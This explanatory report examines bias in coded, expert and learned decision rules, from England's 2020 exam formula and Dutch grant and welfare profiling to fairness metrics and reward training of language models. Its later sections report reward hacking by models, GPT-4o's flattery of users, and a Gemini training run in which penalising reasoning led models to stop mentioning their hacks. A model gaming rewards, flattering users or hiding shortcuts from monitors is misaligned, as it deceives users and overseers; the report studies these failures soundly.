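Learned rules also need an output like the expert scorecard's "outside my knowledge". For brain scans, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (2026) recommends deciding in advance who will review unusable images and uncertain results. The second Epic model needs such an output because its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients in the four health systems met the criteria during that time, so staff should not read a missing score as "low risk".

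The office should refer claims that score close to the threshold, but this won't identify every unusual case, because a model can give a score far from the threshold to a kind of claim that was absent from its training data. The office should therefore also refer claims with few similar records in that data, whatever their score.

### The case for a right to be an exception

Referral depends on the office noticing that a case is unusual. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the people affected should themselves be able to say that their case may be an exception. Training and the usual performance measures rely on averages, so a rule can score well and still be wrong for a particular person. Human officials also make mistakes, but a second official may decide differently, whereas a hiring program that many companies use could reject the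 same good applicant at one company after another.

Cen and Raghavan would therefore reverse the usual presumption when a decision could do serious harm. The decision maker would have to show good grounds for believing that the rule fits the person affected, given how much of their situation it takes into account, how uncertain it is and how bad the harm would be.

Adding more facts about each person helps only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no facts divide the office's 20,000 records among 1,024 combinations, or about 20 records each. Fifteen facts give 32,768 combinations, more than the number of records. Even with unlimited records, some uncertainty would remain. For example, a student's results depend partly on what happens after admission.

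A person could claim the right without proving that the rule had made a mistake. A defendant refused bail can never prove that they would have come back to court, but they can argue that the judge had no good reason to trust the rule in their case. Disliking a decision wouldn't be enough to cancel it, and a well-justified decision could turn out wrong without violating the right.

Overruling a formula on a hunch often makes the results worse, but a claimant may have a decisive fact that the formula lacks. When in doubt, the decision maker can also choose the less harmful action. HMRC could have kept paying Child Benefit while it asked a parent to show that they had come home by ferry. If the parent had emigrated, HMRC would have lost a few weeks' payments.

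## Discrimination in coded, expert and learned rules

Some people are exceptions to a rule because of one unusual fact about them, but when a rule handles a whole group badly, the same mistake affects thousands of people.

The most obvious cause of discrimination is a rule that directly uses a protected trait, such as sex, ethnicity or disability. The benefits office's scorecard would do this if it gave two points to foreign nationals.

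Suppose the office removes those points but keeps the two points for an address shared with another open claim. If recent migrants share housing more often than other people, a shared address is partly a proxy for nationality, though it may also be a real warning sign. Whether the office should use it depends on how well it predicts overpayment and on who gets the extra reviews.

A rule can also make more mistakes about one group without anyone choosing a trait or a proxy. Suppose the office matches claims to bank records by name and date of birth. In a community where many people share a few surnames, the program will more often attribute a stranger's savings to a claimant, even though the £10,000 limit is the same for everyone.

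### England's 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent in a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked their pupils in each subject. Teachers tend to be optimistic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, wrote a formula to keep grades in line with earlier years. Ofqual's interim report of August 2020 gives the share of a school's pupils who would get each grade in a subject as

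*C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade. *q* is the share predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for the recent pupils, and *r* is the share of pupils with earlier results on record.

If 10% of a school's recent pupils got an A, *p* is 15%, *q* is 20% and every pupil has earlier results, the formula gives 10 + (20 − 15) = 15%. In a class of 20, the three highest-ranked pupils get an A, whatever their teachers predicted, and a fourth cannot get one even if they would have earned it in the exam.

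Percentages mean little in a class of four, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer. For larger classes of up to about 15, it blended them with the formula's results. Suppose pupils everywhere are equally good, and teachers everywhere predict an A for 30% of them when 20% would earn one. A college with 100 pupils in one subject gets 20 As from the formula, but 25 schools with four pupils each get 30 in total from their teachers' grades.

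Small classes are more common in private schools. When the results came out for A-levels, exams normally taken at 18, the share of A and A* grades had risen from the previous year by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class size probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since the pupils also changed between the two years.

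The formula lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades. The share of pupils with a C or better fell 10.4 percentage points below teachers' predictions among those from poorer backgrounds, and 8.3 points among the richest. Ofqual had compared the gaps between groups with those of earlier years and reported no evidence that its process had introduced bias. That check treats the earlier gaps as normal and is a weak test for bias in an exemption based on class size. Four days after the results, the government dropped the formula and gave pupils their teachers' grades if these were higher.

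Private schooling and family income are not protected traits in British discrimination law. But a protected group could be affected just as easily when, as happened here, an engineer adds an exemption for a good technical reason and nobody checks who benefits from it.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. Some claim it while still living at home, so from 2012 to 2023 the student-grant agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help choose whose home to visit.

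Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned from a Dutch nonprofit, traces the profile to a pilot project and workshops in 2010. Staff chose the criteria based on experience, "common sense" and patterns they noticed in lists of students. DUO then refined the weights using data on 934 students, but did not document how it had chosen the students. If they came from earlier targeted checks, the weights may have reflected the investigators' habits.

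The profile gave students points for being young and for living near their parents, with a small adjustment based on when they had moved. It then multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. A 21-year-old living 5 to 10 km from their parents started with 55 points, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

| Type of education | Factor | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 | 66 | High |
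| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 | 61 | High |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 55 | Average |
| University | 0.8 | 44 | Average |

DUO's staff then chose whom to visit, working roughly from the highest score down. They were instructed to look for students registered near their parents, a factor already included in the score. Students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

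#### What the audits found

Targeted checks found misuse much more often than random checks did. They found it in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, while random checks found it among 3.6% of students in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. The targeted checks depended on both the profile and the staff's choices, so these figures can't show which of the criteria helped. When Algorithm Audit tested the criteria on the random samples, it found too little support for using age or type of education. It found some support for using distance from the parents, but only in certain ranges.

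The first audit could not measure ethnic bias because DUO has no data on students' origins. Journalists had already reported that, according to lawyers, 367 of 376 clients accused of misusing the grant had a migration background.

In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied counts by origin for more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to compare students with a non-European migration background (born outside Europe, or with a parent who was) with students of Dutch origin. These are the results for 2014.

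| What happened to the student | How many times as likely as for a student of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Profile rated them high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff picked them for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Home visit found no misuse | 3.0 |

The profile did not use ethnicity, but students with a non-European background were twice as likely to be rated high risk, mainly because they were more likely to be in lower vocational education and to live near their parents. The manual step made the disparity much larger. Among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely as the others to be picked.

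Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and did not investigate how the manual bias arose. One possible cause is that the instructions excluded student houses from visits. DUO had checked 366 students in such houses in Groningen in 2013 and found little misuse. The exemption was sensible, as England's was, but it may have shifted visits towards students who couldn't get a room in a student house or didn't want to live there.

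The targeted checks found a lot of misuse among students with a non-European background, but those students were also checked far more often, which is the selective labels problem again. The random samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common in that group.

#### The repayments

In October 2024 a Dutch court threw out the evidence from one home visit because DUO had selected the student in a discriminatory way. The education minister expected other cases to end the same way and announced in November that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand from 2012 to June 2023. According to the minister's letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024), about 10,000 students would get money back. The refunds would cost just over €47 million, and administering them would cost another €14 million.

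Some of these students had misused the grant. The minister called it undesirable to compensate them, but because the selection was biased, DUO had no usable evidence left against anyone, even in the cases it had got right.

DUO began making the repayments in September 2025. A parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), mentions a government plan to pay a further €2,000 in damages to students who had been fined. DUO has meanwhile chosen students for checks at random, and its *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026) covers the development of a replacement process.

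Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. The table of factors supports this, since it raised the scores of vocational students and lowered those of university students, and the random samples did not adequately justify either adjustment.

### Two learned rules

#### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a learned model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and published their analysis in 2023. The model combined hundreds of decision trees, used 315 facts about each person, and was trained on 12,707 past investigations.

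The 315 inputs included protected traits, such as sex and age, and close proxies, such as how well someone spoke Dutch. Being a woman or speaking little Dutch tended to raise a person's score.

The model also used caseworkers' opinions. Some of their written comments were recorded only as 1 for a comment or 0 for none, so praise for someone's motivation had the same effect as a complaint about it. If caseworkers wrote more about some groups than others, the model could learn that difference too.

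In 2021 Rotterdam's audit office warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended it. The city could easily have removed sex from the inputs, but it would have had much more difficulty finding all the ways the other 314 inputs could stand in for it.

#### Healthcare cost as a proxy for need

American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined one such piece of software at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software didn't use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for both groups.

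But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, and cost is only a proxy for need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model therefore gave them lower scores. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the share of qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

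Obermeyer and his co-authors then trained models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the highest scores when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (such as emergency visits) and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Working with the software's maker, they also tried a target that combined cost and health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

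This is the most useful result of the four cases for anyone repairing a learned rule. The records were accurate and the model predicted its target well, so the developers had to change the target.

### Three measures that can conflict

Each of these cases involves a comparison between groups, but there are several ways to make one.

- **Equal selection rates** means that the rule flags the same share of each group.
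- **Equal false positive rates** means that it wrongly flags the same share of the people in each group who have done nothing wrong.
- **Equal precision** means that the same share of flags is correct in each group.

All three sound reasonable, but in most real situations a rule can't satisfy them all. Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 10% of Group A's claims and 20% of Group B's are wrong. In each group, the rule misses 40% of the wrong claims, and half of the claims it flags are actually wrong.

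| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Correct claims flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 12% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 60/900 = 6.7% | 120/800 = 15% |

An honest person in Group B is more than twice as likely to face a review as an honest person in Group A. This doesn't depend on how the office made the rule. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and precision *p*, the definitions alone give

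false positive rate = *r* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. If *r* and *p* are the same for both groups and *b* differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the rule never flags an honest person or never catches a dishonest one.

The office can equalise the false positive rates if it gives up something else. To lower Group B's rate to 6.7% while keeping precision at 50%, it could flag only 53 correct and 53 wrong claims in that group. It would then miss 73% of Group B's wrong claims, compared with 40% of Group A's. If it instead equalised selection rates by flagging 120 claims in Group B, at 50% precision it would catch 60 of the 200 wrong claims and miss 70%.

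### Which measure should matter

This disagreement became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of such white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups (63% for Black and 59% for white defendants in ProPublica's data). Both claims were correct. Recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants, so a rule with similar precision for both groups was very likely to have unequal false positive rates.

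People who favour equal false positive rates care most about how innocent people are treated. Flags that are equally reliable in every group do not help an honest claimant if honest people in their group are flagged twice as often as those in other groups.

The case for equal precision is that a flag should mean the same thing whoever is flagged. If 60% of flags are right in one group and 30% in another, a caseworker who treats all flags alike will be too suspicious of people in the second group. To avoid this, the caseworker would have to take group membership into account.

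Equal selection rates are hard to defend if the groups really differ. An office could achieve them by flagging random people in one group. But the measure doesn't need labels, which is a big advantage when labels are unreliable. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, chose it for DUO partly for this reason. Only 3,179 students in their data had an outcome from a manual review, and DUO had selected those students itself.

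Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object to using any of these as a target. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, they argue that error rates depend on who else is in the group. If 800 more people from Group B made obviously honest claims and the rule flagged none of them, Group B's false positive rate would fall from 15% to 7.5%, although nobody's treatment would have changed. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold, chosen by weighing the harm from each kind of mistake.

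That is a good argument against adjusting a rule until a fairness measure looks right, but a weaker one against calculating the measure, because accurate estimates of risk require accurate labels. The hospital software applied one threshold to good predictions of cost and still passed over sick Black patients.

DUO shows how much the choice of measure matters. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be picked for a visit and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing. If both figures count the same students, the share of visits that found nothing was about half as high for them (3.0/6.2). An auditor who looked only at precision would have concluded that DUO was, if anything, too lenient with these students. DUO also upheld objections equally often for every group, so comparing success rates on appeal would have shown no disparity, although 79–85% of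 the people who objected had a non-European background.

For fraud checks, the false positive rate seems the best main measure, because false positives harm honest people. Selection rates are the best fallback if nobody trusts the labels. For a programme that helps people, such as the hospital's, the worst mistake is to miss someone in need, so recall should come first.

### Why deleting the trait is not enough

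In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly. It didn't, because ethnicity was not one of the criteria. According to Algorithm Audit, DUO doesn't seem to have examined indirect discrimination at the time, and the profile stayed in use for four more years.

A learned rule can reconstruct a deleted trait from other facts. Suppose biased caseworkers recorded overpayments 10 percentage points too often for Group B, which makes up half the records. Four in five people in Group B live in rented flats, compared with one in five in Group A, and renting has no real connection with overpayment. A rule that can use both facts adds 10 points for being in Group B and none for renting. But 80% of renters are in Group B, compared with 20% of non-renters, so if the office deletes group membership, the rule adds 6 points for renting (10 × (0.8 −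 0.2)).

The average gap between the groups falls from 10 points to 3.6, but renters in Group A now get 6 extra points to offset a bias that was never against them. The gap can also widen to 10 points again as the office adds more facts that differ between the groups.

#### Testing for a trait that the rule doesn't use

Removing ethnicity from a rule also defeats the simplest test for discrimination, which is to change a person's ethnicity on the form and see whether the decision changes. If the rule doesn't use ethnicity, the decision will stay the same.

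In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by also changing the facts that depend on the trait. One example is an invented hiring program that uses only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where 1 is best. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5. In the invented population, people from one ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places lower than they otherwise would.

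An applicant with 13 years' experience from the 17th-ranked college scores −4 and gets the job. If the same person had been of the other ethnicity, they would have gone to the 22nd-ranked college, scored −9 and been rejected. The decision changed in this way for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants.

Their tool, Remi, labels each such pair as fair or unfair and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree's branches give readable rules about where the program discriminates. One rule, involving colleges ranked about 15th to 17th and applicants with 12 to 15 years' experience, covers 301 of the 2,250 cases. A total of 97 rules cover 98% of the cases.

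That is a lot of rules for such a simple program. Almost all of the unfair decisions occur when experience minus college rank is between −5 and 0 before the five places are added. The tree splits on one input at a time, so it has to build this diagonal band out of many small boxes. A person who read several of the rules together could probably spot the pattern, but it would be harder with 20 inputs.

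The rules can also serve as a safeguard while the program is running. If an applicant falls inside one of the boxes, the software blocks or changes the automatic decision, or passes the case to a person. In the hiring example, this reduced unfair decisions from 2,250 to 2, whereas replacing the program with a newly trained decision tree increased them slightly, to 2,430. For neural networks, where nobody knew the right answer in advance, the safeguard reduced unfair decisions by 40% to 70%.

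The main difficulty is working out what depends on the trait. Akash and colleagues knew that ethnicity moved college rank by exactly five places because the example was built that way. For DUO, somebody would have to estimate how far from their parents each student would have lived with a different family background, and the results would depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

#### Getting the data for a group test

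An agency that doesn't record ethnicity can't calculate error rates by ethnicity. European privacy law restricts collecting this data, and many people have good reasons not to want a fraud department to hold it.

One substitute is to guess people's background from their neighbourhood. Algorithm Audit rejected this for DUO because students are unlikely to resemble the other residents of their postcode. The consultancy PwC studied neighbourhoods and found signs of bias, but the later figures from Statistics Netherlands suggested the real disparity was larger.

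Another option is to search for badly treated groups without naming them first. Holstege and colleagues used a program that starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster with the most varied results. Clusters chosen for being different will differ partly by chance, so the program measures the differences again on the 20% of students it set aside. It also adjusts for testing several clusters at once.

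For 2014 it produced three clusters. In the worst-treated cluster, 50% of students had a high-risk rating, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. Students in this cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. An estimated 41% of them had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program clustered students by the three facts in DUO's profile and so was bound to find that the profile gave high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents. Anyone could have read that in the scoring table. The connection with ethnicity came entirely from Statistics Netherlands. The method would be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, such as Rotterdam's, which has no such table.

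The arrangement with Statistics Netherlands is the better model for other agencies. Statistics Netherlands combined DUO's records with its own data in a secure environment and released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, with no results for groups smaller than ten. The auditors got their answer without DUO learning any student's background, but only in 2024, twelve years after the profile came into use.

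### Amsterdam's attempt at repair

Amsterdam tried to prevent discrimination in Smart Check, its welfare model, by leaving nationality, sex and age out of the 15 inputs and using a type of model that people could read. At first, most of the applicants it wrongly flagged still had non-Western nationalities. The city could see this bias because it had kept nationality data for testing.

Its fix was to reweight the training records so that the label "investigation worthy" was no longer correlated with nationality. A common method gives each combination of group and label a weight equal to the number of records expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Here is an invented set of 1,000 records, 60% of them labelled "worthy".

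| | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worthy | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Western, worthy | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Western, not worthy | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |

After weighting, both groups are 60% "worthy", so a model has less reason to look for proxies for nationality.

The calculation assumes that the two groups should have the same rate, and it balances only the groups that the city chose. In the 2023 pilot, the reweighted model reversed the bias between Dutch and other applicants and also wrongly flagged women more often than men. The city found no clear benefit to offset the new bias, so it ended the project.

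Amsterdam's pilot showed that a repair to a fraud model can pass a test on old records and still fail on new applicants. The city had designed the pilot to detect such a failure, and it acted on the result. That left it with its caseworkers' usual method of choosing whom to investigate, which should get the same test. One three-month pilot doesn't prove that nobody can build a fair fraud model, though some people take it as proof, and the city might have done better with randomly chosen training cases.

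### Safeguards for each source

#### Coded and expert rules

Coded and expert rules usually have few variables, so a reviewer can examine every one. The reviewer should ask what evidence connects each variable with the outcome and which groups it affects most. DUO could have used its random samples to answer the first question by 2017, and would have had little reason to keep age or type of education as variables after that.

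The review has to include exemptions and the instructions that staff follow afterwards. In England the disparity came largely from an exception to the formula, and in the Netherlands most of the disparity arose after the profile had finished. Algorithm Audit recommended against using the same criterion at two stages, and suggested hiding names and other irrelevant details from the staff who choose whom to visit.

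A variable can be supported by evidence and still harm a particular group. In that case, the agency should look for a substitute that predicts about as well and harms the group less. If it can't find one, it should have to explain why the benefit is worth the harm.

#### Learned rules

Reviewing variables one at a time works badly for a model with 315 of them, because their effects depend on one another. The agency should instead measure selection rates, false positive rates, precision and recall for each group, and repeat these measurements on live cases, as Amsterdam did.

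These measurements depend on the labels, so the labels need an audit too. Reviewers can compare the recorded target with a more direct measure of what the agency wants, as Obermeyer and his co-authors did by counting illnesses. They can also check whether different caseworkers labelled similar claims differently. Rass and Dallinger point out that their regression may find two contradictory rules significant at once, such as "if the address is shared then the claim is overpaid" and "if the address is shared then the claim is not overpaid". One explanation is that two people understood the labelling guidance differently.

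#### Random selection for every rule

Only random checks measure how common a problem is in each group without a rule or official choosing where to look. They also give every rule, whatever its source, the same baseline to outperform.

The samples have to be big enough to compare groups. DUO checked 387 random students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, which at the reported rates means about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. That was enough to estimate the overall rate but far too few for a comparison between groups. If the true rates were 3% for most students and 5% for those with a non-European background, who made up about a fifth of grant recipients, DUO would have needed roughly 5,600 random checks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

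That would have been expensive but not unreasonable. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO checked about 21,500 students from 2013 to 2022, according to a summary by DataGuidance, a legal information service. Making a quarter of those checks random would have been enough. More than nine in ten of the randomly chosen students would have done nothing wrong, but the random checks would have covered every group in proportion to its size.

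## Language models: coded, expert and learned rules in one system

An auditor can read the table of factors in DUO's risk profile in a few minutes, but nobody can read a language model that way, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights. Engineers, experts and data all influenced those weights.

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent, but it can be as likely to repeat a common mistake as to give the right answer. Developers therefore train it further with rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and a program adjusts its weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

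DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used a simple version of this for its R1 model in 2025. It compares each answer with the others to the same question. If an answer earns reward *r*, and the group has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the program pushes the answer's probability up or down in proportion to

(*r* − *m*)/*s*

Suppose the model answers a maths question eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program has no other information about what a good answer is, so whoever builds the grader specifies what the model is trained to produce.

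### Where rewards come from

Rewards come from the same three sources as other decision rules. Engineers can code a checker, experts or developers can write criteria, and a training procedure can fit a grader to people's past choices. Developers often train one model with several kinds of reward. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which describes a model for hard reasoning problems, lists both human preference data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that can use theorem-proving data.

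#### Coded checkers

On maths questions, R1 had to put its final answer in a fixed place, and a program compared it with the known answer. On programming problems, a program ran R1's code on test cases.

A checker whose reference answer is "1/2" may reject "0.5". *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined model answers to a large set of maths problems used for training and found that the checker had wrongly rejected more than 38% of them.

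If the checker accepts one of the two right answers in the example but rejects the other because of how the model wrote it, the accepted one gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38. Training then makes a correct answer less likely. If the checker rejects both, all eight answers get zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem gets worse as the model in training gets stronger, presumably because it produces more correct answers for the checker to reject.

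#### Rubrics and written principles

A letter explaining why a claim was refused has no known answer for a program to compare it with, so caseworkers could write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Suppose naming the deciding fact earns 5 points, giving the appeal deadline earns 4, and promising a payment that the office can't guarantee loses 6. A letter that does all three scores 3 out of a possible 9, or 33%.

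OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests medical answers against criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. A language model scores each answer by deciding which criteria it meets. Developers can use such scores as rewards in training. They can also write general principles and have a model choose which of two answers follows them better, as Anthropic did in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI.

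A rubric is an expert rule, so experts may not agree about it. If one caseworker thinks the promise in the letter is harmless, the same letter scores 100%. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of real work tasks from 44 occupations, the professionals who wrote the tasks also wrote detailed scoring rubrics. Other professionals from the same occupations then compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. These graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time on average, and some of that would be chance, which kappa corrects for. An automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time, close to the human figure, but it also copies the experts' mistakes.

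#### Reward models

A reward model is a learned grader. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and a program fits a score to thousands of these choices. In the usual method, if the answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

This is the logistic formula from the benefits office's learned rule, applied to the difference between two answers' scores. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The scores are based on what people chose, so if raters tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, those will score higher.

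In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of the company's launch tests looked good, though none measured flattery, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. But it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later said that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

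Gao, Schulman and Hilton had studied the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they picked the answer that a small model scored highest out of *n*, true quality followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the picked answers differ from typical ones and grows with *n*, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 and 0.25, quality peaks at *d* = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 3, or the best of about 22,000, quality is a quarter lower, although the small model's score is higher than ever. Searching harder finds more answers that are good, but also more that the reward model overrates.

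Learned graders have a similar weakness even on maths. Huang and colleagues found that these graders recognised correct answers better than coded checkers did on a fixed set of examples. But during training, the model being graded began to produce patterns that the graders wrongly accepted, so its rewards rose without a matching improvement in its answers.

### When a model earns the reward without doing the task

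Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a program can recognise the test inputs and print stored answers.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks in which models could earn a high score through unintended actions. Every model they tested did this at non-negligible rates in most of the eight settings, five of which involved no coding. xAI's Grok 4 did it most often and Anthropic's Claude models least often.

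#### A penalty on the wrong thing

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for the cheating it described there, because a penalty for shortcuts also covered the written reasoning.

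The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In the table, the two relative measures are scaled to start at 100.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

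Anyone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement while hacking was increasing. If the number of hacks rose in line with the solution features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Of these, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a larger one. But the mechanism is similar to that of the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need, because the penalty applied to writing about shortcuts, which is only a proxy for taking them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it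 doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in an engine

The rules discussed so far shape a model during training. An office can also combine a trained model with explicit rules, and *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) distinguishes two basic designs. In the first, the office puts the regulation in the prompt, the text it sends to the model, and asks the model to decide the claim. In the second, the office keeps the regulation as code that a rule engine executes, and uses the model only for jobs that code can't do, such as reading letters.

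A prompted language model can respond sensibly to a situation that nobody coded for, but it may ignore a rule or decide the same claim differently next week. A rules engine applies the same rule every time and can list the rules behind a decision, but it can't use a fact it never receives.

Handschuh and his co-authors describe how their engine, FrameX, works with a language model. For example, a claimant might send the office a letter from their bank.

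1. A rule finds that the claim has an unread letter and issues a request.
2. A separate program sends the letter to the model with an instruction to report any savings.
3. The model returns a value, £10,400, and the sentence it took it from.
4. The program checks that the sentence appears word for word in the letter and that the value appears in the sentence.
5. A rule accepts the value as a fact, and the £10,000 rule flags the claim.

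The check in step 4 catches a balance that the model made up, but not a real balance that belongs to the claimant's mother, because the sentence stating it is in the letter.

FrameX stores every answer with its date, model and prompt, so an auditor can replay a decision later without running the model again. It also distinguishes four results that a carelessly written program would treat as the same blank: a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, a judgement of "unclear", and a question that the available facts can't settle. For a benefits office, this prevents the old mistake of treating a missing figure as zero.

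Handschuh and colleagues catalogue 13 ways to combine models with rules. Four of them show the range.

| Pattern | What the model does | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Model as Sensor | Turns text into proposed facts | Accept or reject each fact |
| Model as Author | Drafts rules and tests | Check the drafts, which a person then adopts |
| Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | Proposes an answer or action | Admit it, narrow it or refuse it with a reason |
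| Fail-Safe Union | Gives a verdict that can only make the result stricter | Take the strictest verdict and treat silence as caution |

Names such as "Fail-Safe Union" can make a design sound safer than it is. If three sources in a Fail-Safe Union each wrongly flag 5% of honest claims, independently of one another, the system flags about 14% of honest claims (1 − 0.95³). That may be acceptable if a flag means a caseworker reads the file, but not if it stops the claimant's rent money.

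#### When the model alone is enough

The first step in the catalogue's guide to choosing a pattern is to decide whether the office needs a combination at all. In some of the measurements behind it, a model alone did as well as the hybrid or better.

One plausible reason is that an engine needs every fact in a separate field. If a decision depends on five facts and the model extracts each correctly 98% of the time, all five will be right in only about 90% of claims (0.98⁵), even if the engine's rules are perfect. A model that decides directly from the whole letter may detect that one figure is inconsistent with the others. Engines also take work to write and maintain, as XCON's owners found. An office should therefore test the model alone on its own cases before paying to combine it with an engine. The engine may still be justified, even if it adds no accuracy, when the office has to reproduce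 and explain every decision.

### Chains of exceptions

Laws often have exceptions to their exceptions. Suppose the office must refuse a claim with more than £10,000 in savings, unless the money is compensation for an injury, unless the claimant received it more than a year ago. If *A* means savings above the limit, *B* means compensation and *C* means received more than a year ago, the office refuses the claim when

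*A* and (not *B*, or *C*)

An engine evaluates this in a fraction of a millisecond. A model with the same rule in its prompt might refuse because the savings are above the limit, without accounting for the compensation.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on 225 scenarios with rules of this general kind. Two sets came from British immigration requirements, and the others from an invented law on certifying spacecraft and an invented construction insurance policy. The models did well on simpler logic, with perfect scores on 43 scenarios about English-language requirements. But in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios wrong. The researchers ran those seven ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong, so taking the majority of several answers would not have helped.

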